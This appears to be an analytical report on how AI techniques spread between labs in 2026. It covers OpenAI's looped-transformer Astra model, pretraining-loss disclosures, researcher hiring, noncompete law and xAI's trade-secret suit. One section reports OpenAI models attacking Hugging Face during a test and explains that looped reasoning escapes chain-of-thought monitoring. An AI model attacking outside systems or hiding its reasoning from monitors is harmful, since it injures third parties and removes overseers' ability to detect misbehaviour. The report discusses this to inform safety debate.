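No open-weight model had reached Mythos Preview's level in AISI's published tests by August 2026. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best ones four to seven months behind closed models. AISI cautioned that this gap did not show whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos announcement, and published its weights soon after. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. That is close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, and well short of the early Mythos Preview's 22.

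The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models was wider on exploits. In a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, the best American models managed to run arbitrary code on an average of 20, while Kimi K3 never did.

GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, may have come closer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch's security index. If that lag held, open-weight models would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. They may need longer because Mythos Preview was so far above the trend, and by late November AISI had listed no newer comparison on its blog that could settle the question.

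## OpenAI's Astra: a technique reported in the press before release

On the evening of 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's unreleased Astra model used recurrent depth, a technique that repeats some of the model's layers. Researchers also call such a model a looped transformer. The story revealed part of how OpenAI had built the model, while the leak about Claude Mythos had revealed that a model existed.

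In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) traced the claim to a single anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. In *Astra*, Reece (2026) wondered whether OpenAI had planted the story to get awkward news out early, but had no evidence. According to the story, the technique had caused concern inside OpenAI, so the source may simply have spoken out of worry.

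Earlier that day, OpenAI had told reporters that Astra would come out "soon", according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On 28 September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 18 November. That was 78 days after the 1 September story.

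Rivals therefore read about the technique only two days before they could use the model, though using it might never have revealed the technique. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, does not mention recurrent depth. Users could see that Astra wrote less reasoning than its predecessor, but Raschka, a researcher who writes about model design, pointed out that a bigger model would also write less.

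### How looping works

In an ordinary transformer, the data for each token passes once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, before the model produces the next token. A reasoning model uses more computation on a hard problem by writing more steps. A looped transformer instead feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before it produces a token.

Suppose a model has 8 shared layers and runs them 16 times, so each token gets 8 × 16 = 128 layer passes. An ordinary model would need 128 separate layers to do the same, with 16 times as many layer weights. The two models do about the same amount of arithmetic per token, so the direct saving is in memory.

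Looping can also reduce computation if the model can reason in fewer tokens. An ordinary 64-layer model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning makes 192,000 layer passes. A looped model that makes 128 passes per token would need 128,000 to write 1,000 tokens, a third fewer than the ordinary model. If it wrote 2,000 tokens, it would need 256,000 passes, which is more than the ordinary model uses.

In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, Kahn (2026) cited studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Savings that large would equal eight months to more than two years of progress at the average rate RAND reported. However, all the looped models that researchers had publicly described were far smaller than a frontier model.

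The technique alarmed safety researchers because the extra passes leave no written record. Labs read a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving. During a test in July, some OpenAI models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded four hours after the story came out. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, he wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used looping, and Kahn reported that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited it to keep the model's reasoning readable.

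### The published forerunners

The idea was eight years old. *Recursive Transformers* traces it to the Universal Transformer, which Dehghani and colleagues published in 2018. According to *Looped Transformers*, Giannou and colleagues (2023) later showed that a fixed set of layers in a loop can imitate a general-purpose computer, and Yang and colleagues (2024) found that looped models could learn step-by-step algorithms with far fewer parameters than ordinary transformers.

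In 2025 Google researchers found that, on many reasoning tasks, a looped model with k layers run L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). On such tasks, the 8-layer model in the example above should perform almost as well as the 128-layer one.

The Information linked Astra's design to a February 2025 paper, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping and colleagues. They trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, using an average of 32 passes through its central block. Its scores on reasoning tests rose with more passes. Huginn did as much computation per token as a 50-billion-parameter model, which 凤凰网 mistakenly reported as performing like one.

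Later developers built looped models with fewer passes.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Passes through the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | 2025 | up to 2.6 billion | 4 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 | 2026 | 3 billion | 2 |
| Loopie | 2026 | 20 billion, about 2 billion active per token | 2 |

Raschka reported that the developers of Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model, found that two passes gave the best trade-off. Further passes added little and used much more compute. Sixteen passes, as in the example, would probably be too many for a large commercial model.

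### What the name was worth to a rival

Rival labs already knew about the idea. In 2025 a joint statement on preserving readable reasoning, signed by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cited the same paper by Geiping and colleagues. In April 2026 *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, by Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu of Google DeepMind, discussed how fixed depth limits ordinary transformers and how models with variable depth could get round this.

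The news showed that a frontier lab had thought looping good enough for its best model, which gave any rival that had tried it only on small models a reason to pay for a large test. But the hint was weaker than the one OpenAI gave with o1, because The Information's story didn't include measurements of how much looping helped.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) found Astra better than GPT-5.6 in practically every category, but only moderately ahead of other companies' models on independent indexes. A rival could not tell from these results how much of the gain came from looping, because OpenAI had also improved its pretraining, the initial training on general text.

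Pachocki was trying to reassure people worried about safety, but his reply may have helped rivals more than the original story did, because it narrowed the range of designs they had to consider. According to the leaked account of GPT-4, that model had 120 layers. If that is right, Astra makes at most about 240 layer passes per token. This could mean 120 layers run twice or 60 layers run four times, but not a large stack of layers run dozens of times.

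Another OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, objected to press reports on technical methods and would neither confirm nor deny this one. He argued that such disclosures speed up the spread of frontier capabilities, so only an extraordinary public interest could justify them.

A rival still had to work out a great deal for itself:

- **Layout.** OpenAI has not disclosed which layers it repeats, how many times, or whether harder tokens get more passes.
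- **Stability.** Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a plain looped model with 318 million parameters got worse beyond three to six passes and collapsed at nine. They had to modify the design to reach 12. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what it did to keep a frontier model stable.
- **Memory.** A transformer stores data about earlier tokens so that it can refer back to them. With loops, the designers must decide which pass's data to keep, and each choice has a different cost.
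- **Data and cost.** It is unclear how much text OpenAI trained the looped layers on, or whether any saving in use outweighed extra cost in training.

### Whether other labs had it

Some outsiders suspected that Anthropic was using looping months before the Astra story. In April 2026 the programmer Kye Gomez released OpenMythos, code for a looped transformer meant to show how Anthropic might have built Claude Mythos. Tech Newsday's *Open-source project proposes loop-based architecture for Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026) called it a testable hypothesis. Gomez worked from public research, and Anthropic had published no technical paper on Mythos to check it against, so the project is not evidence that Anthropic had the technique.

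Three days after the Astra story, Begeek's *OpenAI : Astra inquiète déjà les chercheurs en sécurité de l’IA* (2026) reported that people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were apparently discussing the technique too. That could mean anything from a seminar to a training run. By early December, neither company appears to have said publicly that it had adopted or rejected looping.

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A looped model would show that pattern, but Pachocki had reported the same effect from better pretraining, so we can't tell from this result whether Anthropic used loops.

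Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective depth, but he thought a gradual move to many loops would be very bad, because written reasoning is the best safety tool available. However, looping may make a model cheaper to run, and Kahn added that it could make distillation harder, as OpenAI did when it hid o1's reasoning. A lab could therefore have a competitive reason to adopt looping even if it saved little money.

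Nobody can calculate the length of OpenAI's private edge in looping without dates from inside the labs, which may take years to come out. Pachocki (2026) disclosed in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that OpenAI had seen its first convincing results on training reasoning models in mid-2023, in a project called RLSlow. That was several months before the first press reports of Q* and more than a year before o1-preview. If RLSlow already used the essentials of o1's method, OpenAI's edge over DeepSeek lasted up to about 17 months, rather than the six to twelve that the press reports suggested.

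### A curve without a method

In November OpenAI itself published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model assigns probability p to the actual next token, the loss on that token is −ln(p). A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. OpenAI reported the average loss per token, called log-perplexity, on a fixed set of its own code.

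GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news, a model that scored about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% with GPT-3.5 to about 47% with that model.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The early rate is an average over uneven progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, roughly as much as the fitted line falls over the whole period before February 2026.

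A rival can learn from this that pretraining still has room to improve. Raschka (2026) drew the same conclusion in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* and called the record rare transparency from a closed lab. A company that had been moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning might reconsider.

The curve also gives a rough timetable. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. A rival could use this estimate to judge how soon it must respond, though the recent pace may not last.

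A rival will find it much harder to tell how far behind it is, because OpenAI's test set is private. The rival can measure its own models on its own code and see whether the loss is falling faster, but some code is easier to predict than other code, so a score of 0.76 on one company's code doesn't mean the same as 0.76 on another's.

A rival also cannot infer the effective compute from the loss. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict every token. Suppose each doubling of effective compute cuts the avoidable part by 5%. If the unavoidable part is 0.4, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 110 times as much effective compute. If it is 0.6, the same improvement takes about 7,600 times as much. The published curve does not show which value is closer to the truth.

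Even a correct figure would combine the effects of hardware and technique. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought efficiency gains were a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. That suggests better techniques, but a rival would still have to find out which ones.

Looping could be one of them. The extra passes happen before the model produces each token, so any improvement they bring should appear in the pretraining loss, which written reasoning does not affect. But the faster decline began in February, about seven months before OpenAI released Astra, so something else started it unless OpenAI was already looping earlier models without saying so.

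## Hiring from rivals: Meta in 2025 and Google's losses in 2026

A rival that read about looping in Astra still had to work out how to keep a looped model stable. Hiring someone who had already done it would save much of that work. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to catch up by recruiting researchers from OpenAI and Google.

Meta was well behind its rivals. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, had disappointed users, and it had no reasoning model, unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new research unit. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then offered researchers at rival labs pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, including shares (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model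 since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026).

Zuckerberg told staff about the unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo on 30 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Debuts Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Group, More Hires* (2025). The memo listed eleven recruits and what each had built for a previous employer.

### Who took knowledge of o1 elsewhere

OpenAI published the names of the people who worked on o1, grouped by role. Comparing those names with later news of job moves gives a minimum count of the people who took knowledge of the method to another lab.

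| Person | Role in o1 | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Foundational contributor | Founded Safe Superintelligence, 2024 |
| Hongyu Ren, Shengjia Zhao, Trapit Bansal | Foundational contributors | Meta, June 2025 |
| Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung | Foundational contributors | Meta, July 2025 |
| Jiahui Yu | Contributor | Meta, June 2025 |
| Mira Murati | Executive leadership | Founded Thinking Machines Lab, announced February 2025 |
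| Barret Zoph | Executive leadership | Thinking Machines; OpenAI, January 2026; Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | Contributor | Thinking Machines; OpenAI, January 2026; Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | Supporting and safety leadership | Thinking Machines; reportedly OpenAI again, July 2026 |
| Andrea Vallone | Safety research | Anthropic, by February 2026 |

OpenAI named 21 foundational contributors, the people closest to the method. Five of them went to Meta between late June and mid-July 2025. Counting Sutskever, at least six of the 21 have left. At least 12 people named anywhere on the list have since worked for another lab. The true numbers may be higher, because reporters rarely cover the moves of less famous researchers.

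The recruits had been central to the work. In his memo, Zuckerberg credited Bansal with pioneering reinforcement learning on chains of thought (Siegler, *Zuck's Eleven*). Wei had helped develop chain-of-thought prompting at Google before joining OpenAI. In July, Zuckerberg made Zhao the new unit's chief scientist (Fortune, 2025).

Meta also hired people who had built reasoning models at Google. According to Reuters' *Zuckerberg's Meta Superintelligence Labs poaches top AI talent in Silicon Valley* (2025), Jack Rae had led the development of reasoning for Gemini 2.5, and Pei Sun had worked on reasoning and coding for Gemini.

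None of them had to bring Meta the basic idea, because DeepSeek's paper on R1 had been public for 161 days when Zuckerberg announced the unit. Their knowledge of what came after o1 was more valuable. Yu had helped create o3 and o4-mini, two later reasoning models, and Wei had worked on o3 and on Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI had not published how it built any of these.

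### From hiring to a competitive model

Meta's new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. That was 282 days after Zuckerberg announced the unit and 573 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model and came more than a year after Anthropic's first.

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark a score of 52 on its combined index of tests (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. This outside test matters because Meta had admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to get better benchmark results.

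Meta's published results showed the new model ahead of its rivals on a difficult health benchmark, but it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, against 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was weaker at long tasks done with little supervision, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) acknowledged gaps there and in coding.

Meta improved the model quickly. In *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), published on 2 September, Artificial Analysis scored the latest public version at 61 and a partner-only version at 62. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66. Meta had therefore come close to the leader 429 days after announcing the unit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. On a harder version of Artificial Analysis' index, Fable 5.1 and Astra each scored 53, and the partner-only version of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48.

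These intervals end at a release, so they set only an upper limit on how long Meta took to get the techniques working internally. Meta wrote that it had rebuilt its pretraining over the previous nine months, which puts the start of that work in the weeks after the unit's announcement. Meta did not say when its reinforcement learning first worked.

### How much the recruits contributed

Meta also reported that its new pretraining methods matched Llama 4 Maverick's capability with less than a tenth of the compute. At the average rate in RAND's report, the compute needed halves every eight months, so a tenfold saving takes about 27 months (8 × log₂ 10). The new model came out about a year after Maverick, and that rate would give only about a 2.8-fold saving in a year.

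So Meta made more than two years of average progress in one year. One would expect this if it adopted techniques that other labs already had, and Rae had been a technical lead on pretraining for Gemini. But the improvement looks larger because Llama 4 was a weak starting point. The comparison is also Meta's own, extrapolated from small models, and the industry may now be progressing faster than its 2012–2023 average.

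It's impossible to separate the recruits' effect from everything else that changed. Meta had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI computing and reorganised its researchers, and it could read a growing body of public work on reinforcement learning. Nobody knows what its existing staff would have built with the same chips. But even with ample money, a published recipe and people who had helped to build o1, Meta took nine months to release a competitive model.

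A smaller case suggests that recruits can help a lab much faster. Anthropic, which had already hired two of OpenAI's reasoning researchers, is rumoured to have reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, experienced staff are most useful to a lab that already has a strong base model and a working training system, both of which Meta had to rebuild.

### Moves in 2026

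Some of Meta's recruits soon left, several of them for OpenAI. A single researcher can gain inside knowledge of several labs. Andrew Tulloch, for example, worked on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 at OpenAI, co-founded Thinking Machines with Murati and others, and moved to Meta in late 2025. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that he had put off leaving until Meta launched Muse. He then joined Anthropic to make training and running its models more efficient, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026).

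Four co-founders, Tulloch, Zoph, Metz and Weng, left Thinking Machines within a year. Fortune (2026) pointed out that such start-ups cannot match the cash that large labs pay, even after raising huge sums. Metz moved from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Meta, as Fried reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

A Thinking Machines model shows how hard it is to trace a technique to a person. On 20 November 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that the company had released Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight looped transformer, 80 days after the press story about looping in Astra. Former OpenAI staff founded the company, but that doesn't establish that they brought the idea with them. They had left OpenAI long before Astra came out, and the public research on looping would have been enough for a small model.

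Google's best-known losses came in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, announced he was moving to OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, announced he was moving to Anthropic. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring over Shazeer and part of the team from the start-up Character.ai, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*.

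Shazeer had helped lead Google's work on Gemini and could know recent, unpublished details of how Google builds its main models. Jumper's most famous work, by contrast, was already public, so Anthropic was more likely to gain from his judgement about using AI in science than from any secret about language models.

Unlike a leaked document, a researcher's departure deprives the old lab of skill as well as some of its secrecy. Google still had its code and thousands of the departed researchers' colleagues, and it continued to release new Gemini 4 models in November. It is too soon to see what OpenAI and Anthropic gained, because Meta's first model took nine months and only about half a year has passed since Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves.

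### Why counts of moves disagree

Public tallies differ by a factor of several, mainly because they count different people over different periods.

| Count | People covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 50 moves, 26 of them to Meta | Researchers whose moves between seven labs reached the press | January 2025 to August 2026 |
| At least 10 | "Top" OpenAI researchers who went to Meta | To mid-July 2025 |
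| More than a dozen | Former OpenAI employees who joined Meta's AI unit | Two months to 26 July 2025 |
| 41 of 702 | OpenAI employees who had signed a letter supporting Sam Altman | November 2023 to September 2024 |

Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025*, which combines press reports, lists 50 moves by 48 people, since Zoph and Metz each moved twice. Twenty-six of the moves were to Meta, including 14 from OpenAI and 10 from Google DeepMind. More than half of the 50 moves happened in June and July 2025, so the dataset largely records Meta's hiring spree.

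Small counting choices change these totals. Keenable removed one entry that had listed Zhao's promotion to chief scientist as a second move. It usually dates a move by the press report, which may come weeks before or after the person started work. The second count, from Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta*, included only people the outlet considered top researchers, while the third, from Fortune, covered all employees.

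Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval but overall turnover is shockingly low* used a sounder method for the fourth. It used a data company's figures to check how many people on a fixed list of employees had changed employers. Only about 6% had, even though several famous people left during that period.

The investment firm SignalFire found a much higher departure rate in a different group. OpenAI had kept 67% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind and 64% at Meta (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). New hires are more likely to leave than established staff, and SignalFire's figures cover two years rather than ten months.

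SignalFire also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If these ratios compare the numbers of people who moved, they partly reflect the labs' sizes, since a large lab has more people to lose and a small, growing one has more jobs to fill. No tally measures how much the people who moved knew, which matters more to the spread of techniques than how many moved.

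### What a researcher takes along, and what the new employer may use

According to Axios, labs pay for judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other researchers, none of which they can get from papers and code. A recruit also remembers facts, such as how many times a model repeats its layers or what mixture of problems it was trained on.

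A fact that is valuable because the old employer has kept it secret remains a trade secret even when the only copy is in someone's memory, and the new employer may not use it. Anyone may use what is in a published paper or what outsiders can work out from a product on sale.

**Knowledge of what failed** may save a rival more than the facts do. The Shanghai group that tried to reproduce o1 spent most of its effort on tree search, and someone from DeepSeek could have told the group in a sentence that the method hadn't worked in training. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, trade secrets can include the results of costly research that proves a process will not work. A detailed record of failed experiments can qualify, but a general sense that an approach is unpromising is much closer to ordinary professional judgement.

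A new employer is free to use a recruit's general skill. Someone who has overseen very large training runs may notice sooner that one is going wrong, and know whether to restart it or let it recover. In Cottier's study of GPT-3, lack of such experience was the second-largest obstacle to copying the model, behind compute, and the published training settings saved copiers little.

The old employer can rarely see which of these a recruit is using. A researcher can steer a new team away from a dead end without explaining why, and may not be able to separate what they learned in confidence from what they would have guessed. Labs have sued over departing staff, but a lawsuit needs evidence, which is much easier to find when someone has copied files than when they have only given advice.

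### California and Britain

Most leading American labs are in California, where employers cannot enforce noncompete agreements, which forbid employees to join a competitor after they leave. The ban dates from 1872 and is now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code. It has narrow exceptions, mainly for people who sell a business. Since 2024 it has also applied to noncompetes signed outside the state.

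In some states, a company can try to stop a former employee from joining a rival by arguing that the new job is so similar to the old one that the person will inevitably use the company's secrets, but a California appeals court rejected this argument in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also doesn't let a judge forbid someone to take a job. A judge may restrict what the person does there only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows.

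A researcher in San Francisco can leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Meta on Monday, but must still keep OpenAI's secrets.

British courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the business. Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, reportedly holds some researchers to noncompetes of six to 12 months. Nolan writes that the company keeps paying their normal salaries while they have no work to do, an arrangement often called garden leave.

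At RAND's average rate, a researcher who left with fully up-to-date knowledge and spent six months on garden leave would return with techniques that need about 1.7 times as much compute as the current best. After a year, they would need about 2.8 times as much. Garden leave therefore does most to protect facts that soon go out of date, and less to protect a researcher's judgement and skill in running experiments, which stay useful much longer.

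### Do noncompetes reduce job moves?

Michigan provides the best-known natural experiment on noncompetes. The state had banned them since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while passing a new competition law. Employers could then enforce noncompetes, due to a legal change that was not a response to conditions in the job market.

Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used this accident in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*. They followed inventors through patent records, counting a move when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They compared how mobility changed in Michigan with how it changed over the same period in states that still did not enforce noncompetes. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to those states, so about 92 inventors moved for every 100 who would otherwise have done so. The fall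 was larger among inventors with narrow specialties or with skills that were most useful to their current employer.

*Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) used a monthly government survey from 1994 to 2001 to measure how often college-educated men in the computer industry changed employer. About 2.4% did so in an average month, and the rate was about 40% higher in Silicon Valley. Other computer clusters in California had similarly high rates, which suggests that state law played a part, not just Silicon Valley's culture.

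But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law seems to permit frequent moves without causing them. This comparison is also weaker than the Michigan one, because California differs from other states in many ways and its law did not change during the study.

The results apply only partly to AI labs. Frontier researchers are highly specialised, so an enforceable noncompete might affect them more than the average inventor in Michigan. But a rival offering tens or hundreds of millions of dollars can easily wait for a recruit. A noncompete would then delay moves more than prevent them, and neither study measured delay.

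OpenAI's figures show that staff departures depend heavily on things other than law. The company lost 41 of 702 people in about ten months, or 0.6% a month, a quarter of the average in the older survey, even though Californian law left everyone free to join a competitor. Many moved to Meta the next summer, under the same law, when Meta decided to recruit them and had a great deal of money to do it. Anthropic, also in California, kept slightly more of its recent recruits than DeepMind did, without noncompetes.

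Both studies also count people who move, but how long a private edge lasts depends on when the information gets out. One well-placed researcher may be enough to pass on a technique, so a law that reduced moves by 8% might do little to protect a secret. But if only three or four people understand a technique, delaying one of them by a year could matter a great deal.

### DeepSeek's home-trained researchers

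DeepSeek is the main evidence that a lab can catch up without hiring from its rivals. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston studied the company's staff in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Stanford University's Hoover Institution, 2025). They used publication records to trace the education and employment of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers, including the one on R1.

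They found such records for 201 authors. More than half, 111, had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, most only briefly.

This is strong evidence that most of the team had not learned the work inside an American frontier lab. It does not rule out a few exceptions, because publication records miss jobs that produce no papers. Even one such person can carry an important hint. Researchers can also get American training without leaving China, for example at the large research laboratory Microsoft has run in Beijing since 1998.

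DeepSeek had built its own language models and published its main reinforcement learning algorithm before o1 came out, so its researchers had already gained in-house much of the experience that Meta later tried to gain by hiring. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. Meta, with at least five of o1's foundational contributors on its staff, released Muse Spark 443 days after R1.

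## Trade-secret cases: xAI against OpenAI and others

When a lab sues a rival it suspects of obtaining its secrets, the court filings sometimes include dates and private messages that would otherwise never become public. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused OpenAI of obtaining xAI's secrets by hiring its engineers. A judge dismissed the suit for good in June 2026 because of gaps in xAI's complaint. No court has examined OpenAI's internal records to see whether any of xAI's techniques reached the company.

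### What the law protects

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by honest means. Its owner must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, lists code, model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among the secrets an AI company may own.

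An owner who sues has to prove misappropriation, which means that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret through improper means, such as theft or a breach of confidence. A company can misappropriate a secret without using it, by acquiring information that it knows someone stole. But a company does not acquire a secret just by hiring a person who has one. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the xAI case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, California courts have held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation.

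Independent discovery is a complete defence. The Act does not count independent derivation or reverse engineering as improper means, so two labs can each hold the same technique as a trade secret. A patent would usually let the first lab stop the second from using the technique, even if the second had discovered it independently, but the first lab would have to publish its method to get one.

The legal test for independent discovery is looser than the strict sense of the term. Under it, DeepSeek was free to read OpenAI's o1 announcement before developing its own version.

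In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, made trade-secret cases harder for owners to win. It overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power, as Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reported. The trial court had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered.

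### What xAI alleged

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, and nearly all went to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI accused one engineer, Xuechen Li, of uploading its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and another, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying code and other files to a personal device.

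According to the filings, on 24 July an OpenAI recruiter messaged Li on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, about a link. xAI suggested that the link led to a cloud storage location, and alleged that Li copied the code the next day. In its formal answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) reproduced the recruiter's emails and said the link led to a folder of documents about pay and benefits, to which Li could not upload anything. OpenAI offered Li a job on 28 July, and Li had accepted by 1 August.

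xAI sued Li first. Early in that case it obtained a temporary order that barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files. OpenAI then withdrew the offer, so Li never worked there. On 24 September xAI sued OpenAI as well, and over the following months it changed its complaint twice.

| Complaint against OpenAI | Main allegations | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
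| September 2025 | Li and Fraiture copied source code, and OpenAI had encouraged staff to leave with secrets | xAI replaced it after OpenAI asked for dismissal |
| October 2025 | Named the secrets, including Grok's architecture and training process, and asserted that OpenAI had used xAI's methods | Judge Rita Lin dismissed it on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again |
| Final version, 2026 | OpenAI got Li to reveal secrets in a presentation during recruitment | Lin dismissed it with prejudice on 15 June 2026 |

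In October, xAI also alleged that Li had used OpenAI's network to open the accounts holding the code, and that OpenAI learned of this while onboarding Li. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the fact that Li never started work there.

### Why the judge dismissed the case

When a defendant asks for dismissal this early, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a violation. The plaintiff still has to supply facts, rather than just assert that the rival must have used the secret.

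In February, Lin found that xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, but that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent." Two employees had taken confidential files while talking to the same recruiter on Signal, but she found that this did not make it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged them.

The evidence about the others was weaker. Two had kept work chats on their own devices and later shared them with an unidentified third party. After starting at OpenAI, one had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document about data centres. Lin reasoned that if such facts were enough, any company could become liable by hiring someone who had improperly kept files from an earlier job.

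xAI's early success against Li had made its case against OpenAI harder. As Beck Reed Riden pointed out, Li could hardly have put xAI's code to use at a company where he never worked.

xAI then asked for six months to investigate before it rewrote the complaint. Lin refused in March, because xAI should have investigated before it sued, Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

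The final complaint concerned a training technique more directly. According to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets connected with Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. xAI also claimed that OpenAI was "lagging" in the reinforcement learning techniques Li understood, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT update "could not compete" on complex reasoning.

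OpenAI did not need Li to learn the basic technique, since it had released a reasoning model months before xAI did. But xAI might have found later improvements that OpenAI lacked, and a good researcher could explain some of them in an hour.

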